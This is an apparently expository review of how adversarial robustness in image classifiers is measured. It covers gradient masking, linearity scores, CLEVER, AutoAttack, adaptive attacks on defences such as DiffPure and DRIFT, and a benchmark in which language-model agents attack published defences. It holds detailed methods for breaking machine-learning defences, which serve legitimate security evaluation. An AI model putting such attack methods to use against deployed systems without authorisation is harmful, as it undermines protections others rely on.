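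Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, shows most clearly that useful gradients do not make a network robust. It adds adversarial examples computed from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot affect their strength. On one Inception v3 trained this way, the single-step attack's loss was back up to 18% of the multi-step attack's, almost the 19% seen on an ordinary network. The highest error rate under transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But attacks that took several steps along the network's own gradients still succeeded about as often as on the masked network.

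## Can a linearity score tell robustness from masking?

A network's gradients can become more useful without its boundary moving farther away, as happened with ensemble adversarial training, so a score for one may be a poor measure of the other. Gomes set out to score the gradients. An evaluator who suspects masking normally has to design a stronger attack, which takes time and may fail. Gomes wanted a quicker check that works on any network, much as accuracy on held-out images reveals overfitting. Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree.

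### Five scores for masked gradients

Gomes averages each score over many images:

- The gradient norm is the Euclidean length of the loss gradient at the image. Gomes expected masking to increase it, because a masked network's loss often rises sharply near the image and then falls again.
- The FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine of the angle between the change that FGSM makes to the image and the change that ten steps of PGD make.
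- The linearisation error is the difference between the predicted class's logit after a perturbation and the linear prediction of that logit, divided by the size of the logit.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine between successive steps of PGD. It is high if the attack keeps going in roughly its original direction.
- Robustness information compares two gradients of the gap between the original class's logit and the new class's logit. One is taken at the image and the other at the nearest boundary point that DeepFool can find. The score is the cosine between them.

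If PGD, like FGSM, ends up moving every pixel value by the full budget, the FGSM–PGD similarity depends only on how many values the two attacks move in the same direction. A cosine of 0.72 then means that they agree on the direction for 86% of the values, and a cosine of 0.06 means 53%. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where FGSM ended at (0.6, −0.6) and PGD at (0.6, 0.6), the similarity is zero.

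Only the linearisation error measures departure from linearity directly, since the gradient norm measures steepness. The linearisation error is an average relative error in a logit, whereas γ is the largest absolute error in the loss. Dividing by the logit is a problem because adding the same constant to every logit changes the score but not the predictions or the loss.

### Twenty-five networks on CIFAR-10

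Gomes tested 25 networks, each using one of two common designs, ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28. Three had no defence. Eleven used simple methods, such as adversarial training or Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. The other eleven used published defences.

Gomes tested the networks for gradient masking by attacking them with single-step attacks, PGD, AutoAttack and a method that estimates gradients from their outputs. The main warning sign was much higher accuracy under FGSM than under stronger attacks. Gomes identified six defended networks as masked. Three were trained with single-step adversarial training, including one that had gone through catastrophic overfitting. One had ordinary training with a cap on the gradients that update the weights. The other two were trained with published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation.

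The table gives results for six of the 25 networks at ε = 8/255. The last three columns are accuracies under attack.

| Training method | FGSM–PGD similarity | Linearisation error | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 0.06 | 3.85 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, after collapse | 0.07 | 3.37 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 2.01 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
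| Jacobian regularisation, strongest penalty | 0.67 | 0.49 | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images | 0.68 | 0.09 | 66.5% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| PGD | 0.72 | 0.43 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

Gomes recommends FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity, which both closely tracked the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. Among the 22 defended networks, either score alone separates all six masked networks from the other 16. The similarity is at most 0.48 for the masked networks and at least 0.58 for the others. For collinearity, these bounds are 0.31 and 0.43.

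The gradient norm tracked the gap too, but less reliably. Feature Scatter had a norm of 0.0207, almost the same as the PGD-trained network's 0.0204. Robustness information was the least reliable measure. A masked network trained with FGSM at 16/255 scored 0.79, higher than all but one of the published defences. Gomes suggests that the score depends too much on how well DeepFool works on each network. The score may also be too low for robust networks, because their boundaries are farther away and the gradient has more distance in which to change direction.

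The linearisation error separated the two groups on test images but not on training images. On the training images, two of the masked networks, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, had the lowest errors of all 25 networks (0.014 and 0.019), which made them the most linear by this score. Yet accuracy on those images fell from 100% under FGSM to 60.5% under AutoAttack for Adversarial Interpolation, and from 98.5% to 64.0% for Feature Scatter.

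### Reading a low score and a high score

The ordinary ResNet-18 and the collapsed network have almost the same FGSM–PGD similarity, and PGD succeeds on every image against both. The easiest networks to attack are therefore among the least linear in the study, so a low linearity score doesn't indicate robustness.

A low score doesn't prove that a defence has masked the gradients either, because ordinary training can also produce one. All three undefended networks score below 0.3. The ResNet-18 looks more masked than Feature Scatter by Gomes's main warning sign, since its accuracy is 43 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack, compared with 32.5 points for Feature Scatter. The same design trained for 20 epochs instead of 100 had a similarity of 0.29 and only 3% accuracy under FGSM. The extra epochs made FGSM less effective but left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero.

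A high linearity score means that the gradient at the image is a good guide to the direction PGD will move it, but the score doesn't measure how far PGD has to move the image before the prediction changes. Jacobian regularisation and adversarial training with unlabelled images have almost identical scores, 0.67 and 0.68, but their accuracies under AutoAttack are 10% and 57%. A two-class linear classifier scores exactly 1 however far the image is from the decision boundary.

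A high score may still help an evaluator decide how far to trust a PGD result. On the 16 defended networks that Gomes did not identify as masked, accuracy under AutoAttack was at most 8 points lower than under PGD. The gap was 28.5 points on Feature Scatter and 34.5 points on Adversarial Interpolation.

This use is limited because FGSM and PGD can move in the same direction and both miss an adversarial example. In the earlier example of imbalanced gradients, FGSM and small-step PGD both raise the input value, so their cosine is 1, but the adversarial example lies in the opposite direction. PGD collinearity would reveal this failure, because PGD repeatedly reverses direction once it stalls. Feature Scatter shows that the problem occurs in practice. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 48 points relative to unaltered images and PGD lowered it by only 19.5, so the similarity score compares FGSM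 with an attack that found less than half of the drop.

### How strong is the evidence?

The FGSM–PGD similarity has a built-in advantage because Gomes judges the scores partly by how well they predict the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. If the two attacks produce the same altered image, the network must give the same answer to both, so a similarity of 1 guarantees a gap of zero. The correlation isn't automatic at lower similarities, since two different changes can do equal harm, but it is weaker evidence than a correlation with a quantity that didn't involve the same two attacks. The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack is a better test, though both the similarity and this gap still depend on FGSM.

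The sample also seems small. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 images per network. An accuracy near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. This margin is too small to explain the gaps of 32 to 77 points on the masked networks, but it makes rankings of networks with similar accuracies unreliable. Gomes used 5,000 images for the plots of the linearity scores.

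Gomes acknowledges that the scores depend on the network's architecture and recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same design, so a threshold of 0.5 may not carry over to another architecture or dataset. The study is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, including a doubt about the argument that a large drop under stronger attacks is a sign of masking. The scores are best treated as a promising screening method that needs a larger independent test.

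An earlier score uses a similar idea but needs only one attack step. *Slope* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) compares the rise in loss that the gradient predicts with the actual rise. When the loss rises and then falls, as in the discussion of single-step training, the gradient predicts a large rise but the actual rise is zero. Pintor and colleagues report that this comparison can detect obfuscated gradients. Like Gomes's scores, it measures the gradient's usefulness, not the distance to the boundary.

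### CLEVER estimates distance from slopes

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tries to estimate the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example without running an attack. Its score, CLEVER, starts from a guarantee. Suppose the correct class leads another class by c, and this lead shrinks by at most L per unit of distance within a radius R of the input. If c/L is no larger than R, no change shorter than c/L can put the other class ahead.

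In the linear worked example, c/L is the exact distance to the boundary. The formula also gives a valid lower bound for the flat-topped score used earlier, even though that score's gradient is zero at the starting point. The score starts at 1 and its steepest slope is 5, so the guaranteed distance is 1/5 = 0.2, which is less than the true distance of 0.3.

L is hard to find because it is the steepest slope anywhere in a high-dimensional ball. CLEVER computes the gradient at 1,024 random points in the ball and records the greatest length. It does this 500 times, fits a reverse Weibull distribution (a statistical model for maxima that cannot exceed some limit) to the 500 results, and uses the estimated limit as L.

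A CLEVER score is an estimate rather than a guarantee, and it can be too high. On an MNIST network whose units had capped outputs, the average score was 3.31 when the target was the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached that class on every image tested with an average change of 2.35, so CLEVER must have overestimated the distance on some of them. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class.

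Weng and colleagues also scored networks trained with defensive distillation. CLEVER uses logits, so saturated cross-entropy doesn't affect it. Distillation raised the average score by 20% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10, while the input change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed grew by 3% and 46%. Weng and colleagues conclude that distillation made the networks more resilient. The attack results support a real gain on CIFAR-10, as did those from Brendel and colleagues' label-only attack, but CLEVER appears to overestimate the gain on both datasets.

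### Goodfellow's staircase

CLEVER works without an attack but relies on informative gradients. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows how this can fail by placing a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The staircase rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, which barely changes what the network computes. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which a random point almost never hits. All of CLEVER's samples therefore have zero gradient, and the network gets the maximum robustness score.

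One could object that CLEVER applies only to functions with a limited slope, which excludes jumps. Goodfellow answers by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which has a finite slope and can be made narrow enough that sampling is as unlikely to hit it as desired. With 3,072 input values and 512,000 sampled points, CLEVER would probably hit at least one ramp unless the ramps covered less than about a billionth of the input range. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1 are too far apart to represent such a ramp, so on a computer it would become a jump again. This fits Goodfellow's broader point that rounding creates jumps in every non-constant function on a digital computer, so CLEVER's mathematical conditions never hold exactly in practice.

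Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can use BPDA to compute gradients as if the staircase returned its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. Neither rounding colours from 8 bits to 3 nor JPEG compression made the network look more robust. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after rounding and 0.115 after compression.

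The reply works for masking that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had accepted that removing a known staircase could give reasonable estimates. But it doesn't address the objection that CLEVER fails silently. An evaluator can't tell from a high score alone whether the decision boundary is distant or some unnoticed part of the network has removed the gradients.

### Boundary thickness and a larger test

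Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradually a classifier's probabilities change near the boundary. They draw a line from a training image to an adversarial example generated with PGD. In their main tests, boundary thickness is the average length of the part of this line where the original class's probability exceeds the new class's by between 0 and 0.75.

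Thickness can differ greatly from distance to the boundary. In a two-class linear classifier, a lead of 0.75 in probability corresponds to a score of about 1.95. With weights of length 5, the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39 along any long enough line perpendicular to the boundary. Changing b from −5 to 15 in the worked example doubles the distance but leaves the thickness at 0.39. Multiplying the weights and b by ten cuts the thickness to 0.039 and leaves the distance unchanged. Masking can also distort the measurement, because PGD determines the line along which thickness is measured.

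Yang and colleagues found that five common training techniques, including early stopping and weight penalties, made the boundary thicker and narrowed the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Kim, Park and colleagues checked this relationship and many others in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), using 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied eight aspects of training, such as the architecture, the training method and the amount of data.

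They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Across all the networks, boundary thickness had a correlation of −0.02 with the robust generalisation gap, so it was almost useless for predicting the gap. It predicted the gap much better among networks that had all gone through standard adversarial training, the only kind of adversarial training that Yang and colleagues had studied.

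Correlations with robust accuracy on test images were somewhat better, at 0.32 for boundary thickness, −0.40 for a measure of how fast the output can change near an image, and −0.17 for the length of the input gradient. If two networks are picked at random, the one with the thicker boundary is more accurate under attack about 66% of the time. The one with the shorter gradient is more accurate about 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

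The correct class's average lead on PGD examples did better, with a correlation of 0.60, but an evaluator who has run PGD already has a direct estimate of robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues also measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD instead of AutoAttack, so a network counts as robust in their results if PGD misses its adversarial examples. Their comparison includes only one of Gomes's scores, the gradient norm. *Complexity Matters* (2024) cites their results as evidence that no existing measure fully captures robustness.

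Some scores don't use gradients. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how tightly each class clusters in a network's internal representation with how far apart the classes are. The paper reports that the score matched attack success rates on ten networks and took 1% of the time. Masked gradients can't distort the score, but it uses only unaltered images, so it doesn't directly measure how far an attacker can move the representation with a small change.

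### Linearity as a single number

The case for using linearity to measure attackability rests on its correlation with robustness, which appears on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured linearity on 10,000 ImageNet images by testing how well the loss at two random points predicts the loss between them, as the ELLE penalty does. The average error was about 100 times lower in two robust networks than in an ordinary one, and the more robust of the two had the lower error. However, errors varied widely between images, with a standard deviation six times the average in the more robust one. The results for these three networks do not show what happens when a defence masks its gradients.

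*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a possible explanation. It links fewer linear pieces near the data to smaller gradients, and reports that robustness rose late in training as both fell. It argues, less convincingly, that small gradients help because they make adversarial examples harder for gradient methods to find. That would also be true of a network with masked gradients. The gradient's size also doesn't affect attacks such as FGSM, unless the computer rounds it to zero.

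In their reply to Goodfellow, Weng and colleagues also derived a version of CLEVER that uses curvature. It applies Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' distance formula for the loss to the correct class's lead over another class. This gives a guaranteed minimum distance, provided that the curvature in the formula really is the greatest within the radius. The distance depends on the lead, the slope and the curvature, but a linearity score measures only the curvature. For example, if the gradient has length 1, a linear classifier that leads by 1 has its boundary at a distance of 1, and a classifier with a curvature of 4 that leads by 3 has a guaranteed minimum distance of 1 as well.

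Adding curvature made little difference on a small CIFAR-10 network. When the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.026 with curvature and 0.024 without it. When the target was the least likely class, the averages were 0.051 and 0.057, respectively.

A linearity score doesn't show on its own how many steps an attack needs either, because that number also depends on the distance to the decision boundary. For each PGD attack, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore records the cosine between gradients at successive steps separately from the number of steps before the first wrong prediction. In the linear worked example, doubling the distance doubled the number of steps, although the cosine stayed at 1.

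## Which tests expose masked gradients, and when do they mislead?

Linearity scores describe a network's gradients, but evaluators usually want to know whether a particular attack has missed adversarial examples. Most tests for this involve comparing attacks and looking for results that should not occur if the gradients are useful. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs in 2018, but cautioned that they may not cover every case of masking.

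### Five warning signs

A single-step attack should not beat a multi-step one. PGD can take small steps towards the point that FGSM reaches and correct its course, so if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD has probably got stuck. This test doesn't detect masking in networks whose gradient is exactly zero, because neither attack moves from its starting point and both do equally badly. It can also give a false positive on a linear classifier if the attack is poorly configured. In the earlier worked example, the boundary was at a largest-coordinate distance of 2.86. With a budget of 2.9, FGSM crosses it in one step, but PGD with 20 steps of 0.1 can move only 2 and fails.

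An attacker with full access to a network can do everything an outsider can, so attacks that use the network's gradients should do at least as well as attacks that ignore them. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, failed this test in its designers' own results. With adversarial training added, the network was 80% accurate under their gradient attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. Attacks that ignore gradients can have a small advantage on robust networks too. On Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the label-only HopSkipJump attack found a few adversarial examples that a gradient attack had missed, but both results put robust accuracy at around 90%.

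With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. A failure therefore proves that the search went wrong, even if nobody has a better attack. The failure doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable within a realistic budget, as Mahmood and colleagues' ballot classifier trained on clear bubbles showed. Masked networks can also pass this test, because masking is often worst close to the original image. The flat-topped score used earlier stays at 1 for changes of up to 0.1 and reaches zero at 0.3. With a budget of 10, 97% of random starting points are already adversarial, so the attack succeeds without a gradient. But an attack that starts from the original input with a budget of 0.35 never moves, because the score is flat there.

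Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. This test catches only severe failures, because random changes mostly cancel in high dimensions. In the earlier linear example, with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower the score by 0.96, so a score of 0.5 is easy to flip. A random change would have to be about 29 standard deviations from the average to flip it, and 100,000 samples rarely include one more than five standard deviations away. If masking removed this classifier's gradient, random sampling would not reveal the problem.

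The same test can give a false alarm on a network with exactly linear logits. In the earlier three-class example, one random point in eight was adversarial, but PGD failed because it followed accurate gradients towards a poorly chosen target class.

Finally, a larger budget should make an attack more successful. On Mahmood and colleagues' other ballot network, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose with the budget, a clear sign that the attack was failing. FGSM can fail this test where PGD passes, because FGSM always moves by the full budget. On the curved two-dimensional score from earlier, FGSM lowers the score from 1 to 0.82 with a budget of 0.3, but with a budget of 0.6 it overshoots and the score ends at 1 again.

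Some failures are visible in the attack's log. If the gradient is zero at the first step, the attack never left its starting point. If the score is still falling at the last step, the attack stopped too soon. In the linear example above, PGD was still lowering the score by 0.7 per step when it stopped, and nine more steps would have succeeded. An attack that returns its last point instead of its best one can also discard an adversarial example it already found.

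### Passing the tests with a weak attack

Many papers now include these tests as evidence against masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small module, A3, that shrinks some of a network's internal activations by an amount that depends on their size and on a learned mask. A3 passed all three of the paper's checks. Robust accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as the budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255, and a gradient-free attack succeeded less often than three gradient attacks.

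Their results nevertheless suggest that A3 makes PGD much less effective without making the network much more robust. The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The middle row is for the network trained with A3 but tested with the module switched off.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
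| A3, switched off | 51.56% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| A3, switched on | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

A3 improves accuracy over ordinary adversarial training by 9.5 percentage points under 20-step PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack remains with the module off, so it must come from the way A3 changes training.

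The checks missed this because they mostly compared one PGD attack with another. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss whether it runs for 20 steps or 100, so a misleading gradient weakens both attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits, removes most of A3's advantage. This may be because shrinking the activations makes the network less confident. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, so lower confidence spreads the attack over several wrong classes instead of concentrating it on the easiest one. If two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 0, the first gets about 20 times the weight of the second. Halving both logits reduces this to about 4.5 times.

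### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack would have been a better check than more steps of PGD, because its four attacks fail for different reasons:

- APGD on cross-entropy adjusts its own step size, which avoids the step-size mistake described above.
- APGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) still works when cross-entropy saturates, since multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged.
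- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square changes random square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks break different images. If two attacks each break 40 out of 100 images, with 20 in common, together they break 60. Athalye and colleagues had recommended combining attacks image by image in this way instead of reporting accuracy under the best single attack.

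As Talluri recounts, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. Robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The attacks have no settings to tune, so evaluators can't accidentally weaken them or choose favourable values.

The lack of tuning is also a weakness, since a fixed set of attacks isn't adapted to how a defence works. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested several defences, including JPEG compression, that alter an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. At one compression setting, a vision transformer (a type of image classifier) had 38.10% accuracy on adversarial examples that AutoAttack computed without regard to the compression. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack treated compression as leaving the image unchanged, which gave it a usable gradient.

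### Adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is final, using full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues compare this to testing a model on data its developers have not seen. If the developers change the defence in response, the new version needs a new adaptive attack.

An incomplete attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with a defence by Xie and colleagues that randomly resizes each image and adds a random border before classification. They attacked a small, fixed set of these random choices, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered it computationally impossible to attack the full range. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over fresh random samples from the full range. This reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all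 ten runs.

Adaptive evaluation soon became standard, but it did not make published results reliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected 13 recent defences from leading conferences, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline. The group contacted the designers of each defence before publishing, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

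Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own, usually plain gradient descent on a better loss. They used other methods where gradients were useless. One defence, k-winners-take-all, was intended to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the prediction changes erratically and the gradient carries little information.

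Some of the failures came from the attack's loss function rather than from masking. In five of the 13 cases, the group identified a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search would have failed. For example, suppose an attack tries only to minimise the correct class's logit. At one point within the budget, that logit is 3 and its closest rival's is 1. At another, the correct class's logit is 4.5 and the rival's is 4.6. A perfect optimiser chooses the first point, where the network is still right, so the evaluator wrongly reports that the image is robust, and better gradients would not change that result.

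Test results for one kind of change to the image may not carry over to another. Athalye and colleagues did not find obfuscated gradients in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and noted that its designers had run all the tests on Athalye's list. But in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found that standard attacks can be unreliable on networks trained this way when the attacker limits the Euclidean size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel.

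Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one piece, finding the smallest change that causes an error is a convex problem, so an algorithm can solve it without getting stuck in a local minimum. There are far too many pieces to check, so the attack starts from a known adversarial example on the decision boundary, picks random points nearby, and solves the problem in the pieces that contain them. When it finds an adversarial example closer to the original input, it continues from there. It typically checks 400 or 500 pieces, and they scaled it to networks with more than 2.5 million units.

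Croce and colleagues found that PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated Euclidean robustness, sometimes by a large margin, on networks trained to resist largest-coordinate changes and on some with formal guarantees. The networks were linear enough within each piece for their new attack to work, but the established attacks had trouble finding the right piece.

### Purification and random filters

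Diffusion-based purification requires the most computation of the defences in this dispute. A diffusion model is a generative network that turns noise into images in many small steps. DiffPure adds noise to the input and uses such a model to remove it, which is meant to remove the adversarial change as well. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to differentiate through every denoising step.

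When Guesmi and Shafique attacked a ResNet without taking DiffPure into account, AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only from 67.79% to 67.01%. The strongest version of AutoAttack they could run, which averaged gradients over DiffPure's randomness, lowered it to 40.93%. They did not have enough memory to run the version that combines this averaging with a full gradient.

Talluri writes that Kassis and colleagues settled the matter in 2025 with DiffBreak, a tool that correctly computes gradients through the diffusion process. They found that earlier evaluations had used flawed gradients and had judged each image on a single random run. After they corrected both problems, the defence's robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several purified copies of each image. A second group independently reached the same conclusion.

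Guesmi and Shafique's own defence, DRIFT, also relies on randomness. It places four small filters in front of an ordinary classifier and applies one at random each time the network runs. Training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so an attack designed for one filter should fail against the others. Guesmi and Shafique distinguish DRIFT from gradient masking because its filters are differentiable and its gradients do not vanish.

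An adaptive PGD attack left a ResNet with 3.70% accuracy when it was trained without the parts of training that separate the gradients, and 53.78% when it was trained with them. Accuracy under attacks that ignored the filters was about 76% in both cases. The separation may protect the network because no single small change fools all four filters, in which case the robustness is real. Or such changes may exist, but conflicting gradients make them hard to find.

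The effect of a more thorough search at least partly supports the second explanation. The table shows the accuracy of a vision transformer with DRIFT when PGD averages 5, 10 or 20 random gradients at every step.

| Budget | 5 gradients | 10 gradients | 20 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

DRIFT's main results use five gradients per step. At 4/255, using 20 instead lowers measured robustness by a third, and the last doubling, from 10 to 20, still lowers accuracy by 5.8 points. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to attack four filters, because five draws include all four only 23% of the time if each is equally likely. An attacker could instead run each filter once per step and get the exact average gradient in four passes. Guesmi and Shafique report no such attack, so DRIFT's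 true robustness remains uncertain.

DRIFT also shows that a drop in accuracy as the budget grows is only weak evidence against gradient masking. Under PGD that ignored the filters, accuracy fell steadily from 76.13% at a budget of 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255. At 8/255, this attack left accuracy at 68.25%, while the adaptive attack with 20 gradients reduced it to 18.47%.

### What does a smooth loss plot prove?

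To rule out masking, Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss around an image along two random directions. The surface was smooth, with no steps or plateaus, and almost flat, varying by only 0.00004 to 0.00005 across the plot. They take this as evidence that the gradients are informative.

The plot covers far too small an area to support that conclusion, because almost any differentiable function looks flat over such a short distance. Its two direction vectors have Euclidean length 1, and it extends 3/255 along each, so its corners are about 0.017 from the image. An attacker who can change all 150,528 input values by 4/255 can move a Euclidean distance of about 6.1, which is about 370 times as far.

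An evaluator also learns little about adversarial directions from random ones. The median length of the loss gradient in their tests was 1.67. Since a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, the slope along it is typically 1.67 divided by 388, or about 0.004. Over the width of the plot, that changes the loss by roughly 0.0001, so the tiny variation doesn't mean the gradient has vanished. If the loss were linear, an FGSM step of 4/255 could raise it by up to 10, about 200,000 times the variation in the plot. The evaluator needs to know whether the loss behaves well along that path, which the plot doesn't show.

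Each point in the plot is also an average over 128 random runs, with the same sequence of filters at every point. This averaging removes the disagreement between filters that makes DRIFT hard to attack, so an attacker who averages five gradients faces a much noisier surface than the plot shows.

Guesmi and Shafique also checked the gradient numerically. They moved the image slightly in random directions of length 1, measured how the loss changed, and compared the slope with the one the gradient predicted. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the size of the move. They describe this difference as small, and it is small compared with the length of the gradient, but the slope in these random directions is itself only about 0.004, so an attacker's gradient of all zeros would have scored about as well. Comparing the two slopes along the gradient, where the predicted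 slope is 1.67, would be a far more demanding test.

### A defence that admits to masking

The last layer of a classifier usually scores each class with a weighted sum. The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) instead scores each class by the distance between the image's internal representation and a typical point for that class. This point mixes a stable average over the training data with an average over the current batch of images, grouped by the labels that the original last layer predicts. If a small change to an image alters its predicted label, the batch average shifts abruptly and so do the scores.

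Wang states that this design obfuscates gradients and that an ordinary evaluation would create a false sense of security. An early version that used only the batch average seemed robust until attacks on the original last layer broke it. The final evaluation therefore computes adversarial examples on two substitutes and tests them on the real network. One substitute is the original last layer. The other replaces the all-or-nothing labels with probabilities, which removes the jumps. Wang also runs Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, on the real network and reports the lowest accuracy over all these attacks.

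The claimed gains in robust accuracy are modest, at 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points on four CIFAR-10 networks that already had adversarial training. The best of the four rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.8 points.

Confirming such small gains takes a very reliable attack, and there are reasons to doubt this one. The smooth substitute changes the network's output as well as its gradient, and the same kind of change made attacks on thermometer encoding much less effective. To save computation, Wang also used a quarter of the test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100, and left out FAB. The original networks were tested with the same cuts, but a weaker attack may miss more adversarial examples on networks with obfuscated gradients than on those without. Wang is open about these weaknesses. The obvious next test is an attack that keeps the network's real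 output.

### Does masking at least raise the attacker's costs?

Wang suggests that obfuscation may make attacks harder in practice, even if it doesn't count as robustness in an academic test. Real attackers have limited time, money and skill, so a defence that made them use a thousand times the resources might be worth having even if it removed no adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues reply that it is not meaningful to limit an attacker's computation artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps. This is persuasive for forms of masking that take almost no extra computation to get around, such as saturated cross-entropy. For DRIFT, using 20 gradients per step instead of five takes four times as much computation, and running each filter once would take less than the original attack.

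Purification is a harder case because it can be slow. In Guesmi and Shafique's measurements, DiffPure took about 17 seconds per image at its slowest setting. An attack with 40 steps and five random runs per step needs 200 passes, which take almost an hour per image before any gradients are computed. But the defender also spends 17 seconds on every image, harmless or not, while the attacker needs only one success. The attacker still runs 200 passes for each one the defender runs, the same ratio as for this attack on a fast network. DRIFT, by contrast, adds only 0.4 milliseconds per image.

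The argument for masking is stronger for services that limit how often a user can query them, since label-only attacks need thousands of queries per image. Even there, masking adds little, because outsiders have no access to the gradients anyway and transfer attacks can work with few queries or none. If a defence does increase the effort an attack takes, its designers should report the increase in steps, queries or hours instead of presenting it as robust accuracy.

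### Automating the attacker's work

Testing a defence often requires an expert's time more than any other resource. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) turns this work into a test for AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce images that fool the defence. Scoring only requires measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

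Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. These gave 51 implementations, since some papers contain several defences and some defences have more than one version. The group added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible.

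An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Since the exercises use ideas from the same literature, the gap suggests that untidy research code was a bigger obstacle than the defences. Giving the agents a paper that described a successful attack did not help much.

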